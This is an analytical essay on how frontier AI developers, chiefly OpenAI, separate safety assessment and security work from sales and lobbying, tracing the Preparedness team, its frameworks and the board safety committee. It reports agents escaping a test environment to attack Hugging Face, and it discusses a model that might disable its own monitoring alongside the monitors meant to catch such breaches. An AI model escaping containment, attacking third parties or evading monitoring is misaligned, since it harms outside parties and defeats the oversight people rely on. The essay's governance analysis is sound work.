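# Separating AI developers' security and dual-use work from their commercial and policy functions

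## What is to be separated, and by what means

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell their models and lobby on the laws that govern them. They also guard the models against theft, test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network, and decide how much of what they find to tell governments. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the companies racing to build the models also evaluate their safety and decide what the public should know. Both are campaigning for a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers, but their description of the companies' roles is accurate.

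A narrower question inside each company is how far to separate security and dual-use staff from sales and lobbying staff, and what would keep them separate. Making them a separate team on the organisation chart is only part of the answer, because the team may still depend on others for its budget, its data and its members' jobs.

### The work and the functions

Security work means protecting models, code and systems from theft and misuse, and keeping AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) inside their test environments during testing. It includes vetting new staff. Anthropic has warned investors that intruders might take jobs there under false identities to reach its proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Containing agents during tests became a public issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test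 environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a useful distinction between "containment measures" and "deployment measures". Containment measures are the information security that stops a model from being stolen or from copying itself out of the developer's systems. Deployment measures are safeguards against misuse by customers, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The frameworks in the title are a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides.

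Dual-use assessment tests whether a model could seriously help with harmful ends as well as useful ones. For example, an assessor might ask the model the questions an untrained person would have to answer to grow a dangerous pathogen, then judge how much closer the model's answers would bring that person to succeeding.

The commercial function includes the teams responsible for products, sales, revenue and launch dates. A typical task is promising a corporate customer that a new model will be ready in a given week. The policy function lobbies, briefs officials and speaks for the company on law and regulation. It does not include the teams that write rules for users, which developers also call "policy" teams. One matter the policy function worked on in 2024 was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024)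 recounts that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation instead, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly on such grounds.

### Selling to governments, lobbying them, warning them

A company's staff may visit a government office for any of the four kinds of work, and their purpose matters. A salesperson bidding to supply an agency wants to please a customer. A lobbyist arguing about a bill is an advocate, and officials know to discount what advocates tell them. A report of a dangerous test result or a security breach is useful only if the official can take it at face value.

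The law has begun to require some reporting. Stelling and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI obliges its signatories to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and that a California law, SB-53, obliges large developers to publish theirs. But a framework states what a developer intends to do and does not report particular bad results. Freedman and Hadfield write that the public knows about the incidents of July 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them.

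A developer can also have several dealings with the same government at once. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed, for June of that year, an unresolved dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and a then-unsigned executive order that could require developers to share new models with regulators before release. A company in that position might be in a dispute with one department while giving its most sensitive test results to another.

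### Two conflicts of interest

A finding that a model is dangerous can delay its launch and the revenue it would bring, and at Anthropic a month's delay would show in the accounts. Anthropic described this pressure in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, that Anthropic regards a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, and that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Two customers bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

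How staff experience this is harder to document. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch, and that Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Nine days may have been enough; the report does not establish what a longer test would have found. Commercial interests can sometimes favour raising problems. Anthropic also warned investors that capabilities discovered after release could force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", so a sales chief planning a year ahead has more reason to want bad news early than one focused on the end of the quarter.

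The other conflict concerns lobbying, which can create pressure either to overstate or to understate a finding. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A policy team telling legislators that voluntary rules suffice therefore has a motive to understate a finding, though this does not show that any policy team has done so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, accuses the company of playing down the danger in its prospectus to sound like a normal business, but that document was written for investors rather than legislators.

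A company that wants regulation, or wants it to fall on its rivals, has the opposite motive. Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty targets in September 2025. Senator Chris Murphy then called for tougher rules. Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already made a similar charge of "regulatory capture", in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports the accusations but gives no evidence that lobbyists had shaped the finding.

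Still, the episode shows a problem that arises even when everybody behaves well. If a company is known to want a law, its opponents will treat each danger it reports as an argument for that law, and a true warning will be less persuasive. This is a reason to keep assessors separate from the policy function as well as from sales. A team that reported to the chief lobbyist instead of the head of sales would still have a superior with an interest in its findings.

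### Five levers of independence

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people control a technology only if they have the information, authority, independence and time to act. Independence needs to be broken down further, because a company can grant much of it on paper while withholding the part that matters. Five levers cover most of what a company can grant: the reporting line, appointment and removal, funding, decision authority, and access to information.

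A team's reporting line is the chain of managers above it, who set its priorities and judge its staff. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. This arrangement keeps the teams out of the sales department, but the executive above them is also responsible for research, and the arrangement doesn't settle whether they can delay a launch. Even a direct line to the board may carry little power. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that under the "three lines model" of corporate risk management, some staff take the risks, others monitor them, and internal auditors check both groups and report directly to the board. But auditors can report to the board every month and still have no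 effect on release dates.

The team's independence depends partly on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them. Caputo examined the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, as it stood in October 2024. The company's leadership appointed the members, they rotated yearly, and the published rules gave them no protection against removal. A developer could instead give its chief assessor a long term that only the board could cut short. She could then speak her mind, but she would have few findings to report if the chief executive still set her budget and chose which results reached her.

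Funding can compromise a checker that is otherwise fully independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was a separate company with its own managers, but its client Enron paid it millions, and it approved Enron's accounts; neither company survived. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to show why a checker should not depend on fees from the firm it checks. Money alone does not ensure that a company listens to its assessors, however, and in AI it may not even enable them to run tests, because they need computing power that the company's own researchers also want. A team with guaranteed salaries but no computing power could do very little. Wang and Soni report Anthropic's own figures, which show that safety work received roughly 6% of the company's research computing in a sample week it chose in July 2026.

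Decision authority is the power to stop or delay training, internal use or release, as distinct from the power to advise. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve developers' frameworks and found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider". The comparison scored written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse. An officer with the formal right to block a release may have little real power if they learn of the results only from the product team, or can be fired immediately for using that right. The officer must also be willing to use it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

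Access to information is the means of separation that developers have lately been most willing to grant. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the step but point out that it gives the evaluators neither pay from a source other than the company nor any power to stop what they see. An overseer can equally have power but lack independent information. Caputo observed that OpenAI's board could overrule the chief executive on safety but learned of dangers from groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

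### The case for integration

OpenAI has argued that the drawbacks of separation are too great. When it merged its safety and research teams, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions on models, products and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

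This argument has considerable merit. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour independent supervisors, observe that a release follows perhaps hundreds of smaller decisions about which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A team that arrives in the last two weeks can only approve the finished model or oppose its release. If one of its members had worked with the researchers from the start, she might have persuaded them in an afternoon to drop a dangerous set of training data, without a veto or a record of one.

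Separated assessors may also know less. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, as Freedman and Hadfield concede, and overseers depend on the people they oversee for information. Over lunch, researchers will mention odd results that they would not write down for an inspector.

The argument is even stronger for security. Whether an agent stays inside its test environment depends on how engineers set up networks, passwords and logs, and a mistake in any of them can let it out even if the rules are well written. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. A security department that worked at a distance from the engineers could have forbidden this and still not noticed it. Speed also matters, because an intruder can keep acting while two departments try to agree on a response. Caputo, who wants more independence,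 accepts that every added check slows decisions and uses resources that could have gone into the benefits of AI.

Most of these points concern where people work, but the conflicts of interest depend on who evaluates them and who can change or withhold their findings. An engineer can work alongside the people who build the model and still report her findings to someone else, who also decides on her promotion. She may be less candid about colleagues she is close to, and no reporting line removes that risk. But Chen's "role in shaping" launch decisions is influence, and a team with influence can still be overruled.

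### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model in ten days. Its sales team has signed customers who expect access on that date, and its policy team is lobbying on an AI bill. A staff assessor finds that the model gives a person without scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. This result crosses the threshold in the company's safety framework.

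The assessor will presumably report a finding to her manager. It may then go to the chief executive, the board or the head of product. The order matters because whichever of them hears first can ask for another round of tests or milder wording before the others know.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be launched. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Somebody then has to decide whether the protections are good enough, and Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes such judgement calls, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the invented case, the protections may take longer than ten days to build, and the company would then have to delay the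 launch or lower the standard. The person who can lower the standard therefore has as much power over the launch as the person who can delay it.

The developer has to decide who tells the government about the result. The assessor understands it best but may not know any officials. The policy team knows officials well but wants something from them on the bill. If one of the signed customers is a government agency, the sales team will be talking to it that same week.

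## OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, OpenAI set up a team of assessors like the one in that invented case, called Preparedness. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team, which had written rules to follow from December. It was one of three safety groups at OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore also published. Safety Systems looked after current products such as GPT-4, and Superalignment worked on controlling AI smarter than people, which did not yet exist. Preparedness dealt with catastrophic risks from the models that OpenAI was training or about to release.

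### How a finding travelled

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the team to score each frontier model in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning the ability to act and survive without human direction. The possible scores were low, medium, high and critical. In biology, for instance, a model scored high if it would enable someone who had taken an introductory university course to create a known threat.

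Each model received one score with its safeguards off and another with them on. With the safeguards off, testers also used versions trained for the misuse in question, to find the worst the model could do. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" with its safeguards on, and not to continue developing one that still scored "critical".

A finding then travelled in four steps:

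1. The Preparedness team ran the tests and wrote a monthly report with its results, its forecasts and any protective steps it proposed. The report went to the Safety Advisory Group, to OpenAI's leadership and to the board.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, judged the strength of the evidence. Its chair sent the case to the leadership with a draft of what to do next, and copied in the board and the team.
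3. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or somebody he designated, made the decision.
4. The board could demand more information, reverse the decision or order a different course.

If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the group for an urgent review.

Access to information was the team's strongest lever of the five. Its reports went straight to the board, so a director could compare what the team had written with what the leadership later did. However, the leadership or the chair of the Safety Advisory Group could make the reports less frequent. The team had very little decision authority. Neither it nor the group could stop a launch, and OpenAI added a sentence to make clear that the leadership could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board, an arrangement that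 Caputo criticises.

OpenAI wanted a variety of perspectives in the group, and its rules did not exclude the heads of sales or lobbying. It also told the group to recommend the least disruptive measures compatible with safety and to treat a pause as the last resort. That is a reasonable instruction for an adviser, but it meant the group did some of the executives' job of weighing safety against business before the case reached them.

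OpenAI included two worked examples. In one, the team discovers a better way of prompting and forecasts that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. It asks for an urgent review, the group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees to hold back training until safeguards are ready, and the board lets the decision stand. The other example, about persuasion, also proceeds without disagreement. Neither covers a chief executive who disagrees with the team, which would test the team's independence.

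### A promise of computing power

The 2023 framework contained no budget for Preparedness. By contrast, in July 2023 OpenAI promised the neighbouring Superalignment group 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then, for use over four years.

Fortune, citing insiders, reported in 2024 that the group never got it. Outsiders had no published breakdown of OpenAI's computing to check this against. In May 2024 the group's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the group. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

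Even if OpenAI had delivered all the promised compute, the pledge had weaknesses as a guarantee. It was a share of the compute the company had on one date, so it would have become a smaller part of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI was also free to dissolve the team that was to receive the compute, and ten months into the four years the team no longer existed to claim the rest.

Superalignment was one of the groups that Preparedness was supposed to consult, and other groups closed after it did. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. Some of the team's projects moved to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI also later disbanded, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

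### Two heads in eighteen months

Preparedness survived these closures but lost its leaders. In July 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had moved Madry to work on AI reasoning. The company did not publicly announce the move. One former senior employee, speaking anonymously, later gave the opinion that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there with any power. The transfer was easy because the framework gave the head of the team no fixed term and the board had no part in choosing or moving him.

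His successor was Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an experienced manager, with Tejal Patwardhan running the team day to day. In the spring of 2025, Quiñonero Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had left the post and become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI had meanwhile reorganized the preparedness work. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared it, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, and that all governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal.

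By April 2025 the team had lost its second head, and OpenAI was describing the team's work as spread among other teams. Agarwal's group now judged which safeguards a model needed. That may have been an improvement in some ways, because a standing chair responsible for every such judgement can build up experience and apply one standard. But Agarwal still owed her post to the leadership whose plans she was assessing.

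### What the new framework changed

OpenAI issued a second version of its rules in the same week. It promised a sharper focus on particular risks and stronger requirements for reducing them in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The full text, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI moved persuasion from the framework to rules on how customers may use its products, and made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for further research.

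It also dropped the scores "low" and "medium", which it said had played no part in the actual work. Before a release, staff now had to send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report with the test results. For a model above a threshold, they also had to write a Safeguards Report describing how harm might occur, what would prevent it and how well the protections worked. The group could recommend release, ask for more tests or propose further safeguards. The chief executive or his delegate still made every final decision.

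The rewritten framework gave a better account of how to judge safeguards. The 2023 method was to rerun the same tests on a model with its protections switched on, which OpenAI now called flawed. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave while in use inside the company, but considered it not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

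Changes to the team's own position attracted less notice. The 2023 text gave Preparedness its own list of duties, but the 2025 text does not mention the team. It also drops the monthly report, and with it the team's direct line to the board. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to give directors the relevant documents without their having to ask. In 2025 it instead promised the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major releases. Under the 2025 text, the leadership no longer had to consult the board on appointments to the advisory group.

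Outside checks also became weaker. The earlier rules had provided for independent auditors to check the scores on a schedule that the advisory group would set. Under the new rules, outsiders would test a model if OpenAI thought the release warranted it and suitable testers were available. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted safety drills at least yearly, partly to rehearse its response under "the pressures of our business or our culture". It now gave them less priority than continuous attempts to break its safeguards, which can find a faulty filter but do not rehearse a dispute between an assessor and the chief executive over a launch date.

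Another clause allowed OpenAI to relax its protections if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the danger, say publicly what it was doing and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are substantial, but an assessor would be applying them just when the sales team most wanted the protections relaxed.

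Under the new text, OpenAI would halt development of any model that reached the critical level, the category for the most dangerous models, until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model got that far.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, left these rules in place and refers readers to the 2025 text for how the company makes release decisions. The people who may propose amendments to the framework include a "Head of Preparedness", the general counsel and the chief information security officer. The legal department runs the amendment process.

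### The dispute of August 2026

That head was Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February 2026 and who held the post for about five months. His arrival meant the work had a named leader again, and recruiting from a competitor suggested that the company took the post seriously.

In July the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders soon asked whether the models responsible had already reached the critical level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that they had, on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the same month, and Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety.

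In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its risk areas, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The company was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

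OpenAI denied the central claim of the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

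The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the newspaper's account without asking OpenAI for comment, which the site later acknowledged it should have done. In its correction, the site said that the division of the work by subject is not in dispute. OpenAI also did not deny that Scandinaro had moved to a narrower job studying the implications of self-improving AI. Engadget reported staff cuts, but The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

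Whether three specialists who report to the same executive are a team remains in dispute. OpenAI can fairly say that the people and the work are still there, but if nobody has replaced Scandinaro, the Financial Times can also fairly say that a unit with its own head has gone. OpenAI's statement named no replacement. Jain heads safety as a whole, and no executive below her has the job of arguing for all three subjects together if catastrophic risk competes with her other responsibilities for staff or computing power.

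### Specialists near the work, or nobody with the whole picture

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist, which cited the Financial Times. The Next Web gave a fuller argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten because the people who write its assessments are not the ones closest to the models.

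An early test came within about a week of the team's reported end. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The tests had taken place over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Somebody had therefore found a serious problem and got a quick response despite the team's reported closure.

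This is good evidence that OpenAI could still act on a bad result, but weaker evidence for the new structure, since the thresholds came from the old structure and the tests may have too. The attack on Hugging Face had also put everybody on alert. OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision. Under its 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, but the company wrote only that the results and expert assessments had "led us to conclude" as it did.

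The argument for a single team is that the dangers overlap. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods on its own might get past its test environments and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Suppose the biology lead approves a model because monitoring would catch anyone asking it for help with a pathogen, but the cyber lead learns that the model can switch the monitoring off. Each has assessed their own subject correctly, but the model is still unsafe, so someone has to read both reports together.

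According to OpenAI, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could both do that. The arrangement might work well if they have the time and staff. A dedicated head of preparedness would have had fewer distractions, and outsiders would have known whom to hold responsible.

Under the written rules, the team gathered evidence and made recommendations, and from 2023 onwards the chief executive or his delegate decided. The rules do not support The Next Web's claim that under the old structure a named team "owned" the decision that a model had become too dangerous. Breaking up the team did not remove a veto, because the team never had one, or the monthly report to the board, which had disappeared from the rules sixteen months earlier. If the Financial Times was right, the breakup in July 2026 removed a leader and a group of colleagues who looked at all the subjects together. That is a real loss, but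 the team had already lost most of its formal independence.

### New rules after Astra

Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a wider response. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now wanted an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI had expected to make this revision before any model reached the critical level, but it was still unfinished when the company had a model that might have reached that level.

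Some Astra training continued where it met the new security requirements. This complied with the 2025 rule on halting development only if those requirements were adequate safeguards for the critical level, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

One of the new measures gave safety staff more immediate power than Preparedness had ever had on paper. Automated monitors watch the models during training and testing, and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore enough to stop the work, whereas in an ordinary dispute over a launch the work continues until an executive stops it. However, the power covers only an agent misbehaving inside the company's systems, and would not help an assessor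 who thought that a finished model was too capable in biology. Research staff, who want their experiments to finish, also take part in the decision.

The monitoring also gets its computing power differently from Superalignment. By OpenAI's own estimate, it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The resemblance to the old Superalignment pledge is a coincidence. Superalignment had to obtain its share from people who wanted the same chips for other work. Monitoring is a condition of running the work, so researchers who want to train a model with access to tools must also provide the computing power to monitor it. This gives them a reason to press for monitoring that uses less.

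Glaese said publicly that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her stance shows the best argument for putting research and safety under one person, which is that an executive with authority over the researchers can order them to stop and expect them to do so. The drawback is that her own research falls behind while they wait.

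By November the advisory group's role in the process had become less clear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It gave the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI wrote that the conclusions of these reviews "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 rules required the group to examine every release within the framework's scope. The blog post does not amend those rules, and the phrase may just be imprecise wording. But if the rewritten framework also contains it, OpenAI's leadership will be able to choose which findings the group sees.

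## OpenAI's board safety committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of OpenAI directors, sits above the staff advisory group and the executives. Its chair does not work for the chief executive. OpenAI says the committee can delay a launch, which the Preparedness team never could.

OpenAI set up the committee six months after its board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode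 is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if directors blocked a dangerous model, but it does show that a board may be unable to use a legal power if staff and investors both oppose it. Delaying one model for a month would provoke them much less than dismissing Altman did.

### From recommendations to a power of delay

The board created the committee in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left. According to OpenAI (2024), it was led by four directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Altman and Bret Taylor, with Taylor chairing both the committee and the board. Five senior employees also joined, including Aleksander Madry, then head of Preparedness, and Matt Knight, the head of security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

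This committee was well informed but hardly independent. Its employee members ran much of the work under review, and they worked for Altman, the chief executive, who was also on the committee. Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's role might attract scrutiny, given Leike's public criticism of the company's priorities.

In September 2024 OpenAI changed the safety committee's membership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described an "independent Board oversight committee" led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members.

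Fortune (2024) reported that the committee had gone from making recommendations to being able to delay launches. OpenAI's wording was less clear, saying that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", where Altman still had a seat. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if Kolter's committee wanted a delay and the other directors did not.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to connect them more closely. "Policy" may have meant the people who write rules for users rather than the lobbyists. Either way, OpenAI was separating the overseers from management while moving the staff who produced the overseers' evidence closer to the rest of the company.

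### The conditions of October 2025

In 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring because attorneys general supervise charities. Under state law, Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. After more than a year of review, the two officials let OpenAI turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, including the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

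The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) both set out conditions for the safety committee, which belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company. The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

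California also required the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is normally stronger than a power to halt, because a launch that needs the directors' approval cannot go ahead simply because they failed to act in time.

The contract would show how strong this right is. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but had not published it by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring. OpenAI had also not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's general authority. Its Preparedness Framework, last revised before the restructuring, did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards.

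The conditions mention halting only for releases. The committee also oversees model development and could presumably demand safeguards during training or testing, but neither document explicitly states that it can stop either activity. This omission matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they deal with safety and security issues. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest". California applied the same rule to the committee's members. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, called this rule and the power to halt releases the restructuring's two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End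 of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The rule will be hard to enforce. Someone first has to decide whether a question concerns safety or security, and a launch date could count as a safety question or as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not publicly explained where it draws the line. A director can also follow the rule and still make the decision that is best commercially. If she believes humanity is safer with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals, she can argue for a fast launch on the mission alone. The nonprofit also has a financial incentive to avoid delays, because it holds about 26% of the company, by Stokel-Walker's figure, and a delay that lowers the company's value leaves less money for charity.

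Even so, these conditions bind OpenAI more firmly than its safety frameworks, which it can rewrite at will. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the agreement. The committee's members have less protection. California's text names Kolter as the first chair but gives him no fixed term and does not require notice of his replacement. Delaware must get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing him.

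### Directors on two boards

Kolter is not allowed to sit on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to ensure that a second nonprofit director was not on that board either, and the others could serve on both. In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

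Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain pointed out that D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run the financial firms Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. These ties give the directors an interest in the product's commercial success, though not necessarily in rushed launches, since a banker has good reasons to fear a faulty model.

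One advantage of shared directors is that they hear the company's plans first-hand. California tried to give Kolter the same knowledge without giving him a vote on the company's board. He may attend every meeting of the board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two directors outside that board. California calls for one "current" nonprofit director besides the chair, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, but the state may well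 accept Christiano.

Christiano has shown that he is willing to criticise OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and called the figures subjective. But if the four members named in 2024 are all still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board and could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

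Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The foundation said he would recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This keeps him from testing OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing the company for its nonprofit, but it also means the government cannot use one of its most experienced advisers on that work.

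### Who briefs the committee

When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said its leadership would brief members on safety evaluations before major releases. Members would also receive regular technical reports and meet safety and security staff. These meetings could be valuable because a director can ask an engineer what the briefing left out, provided she knows what to ask. Kolter's right to the company board's information doesn't help if executives have kept something from that board too. Under the 2023 rules, the Preparedness team's monthly report might have supplied the missing information.

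In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). This is one former executive's recollection, and the board she described is separate from Kolter's committee. The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the case was about the company's conversion to a for-profit business. If Murati is right, even a senior executive could be misinformed about whether a model needed review, and directors who meet occasionally would find such an error harder to notice.

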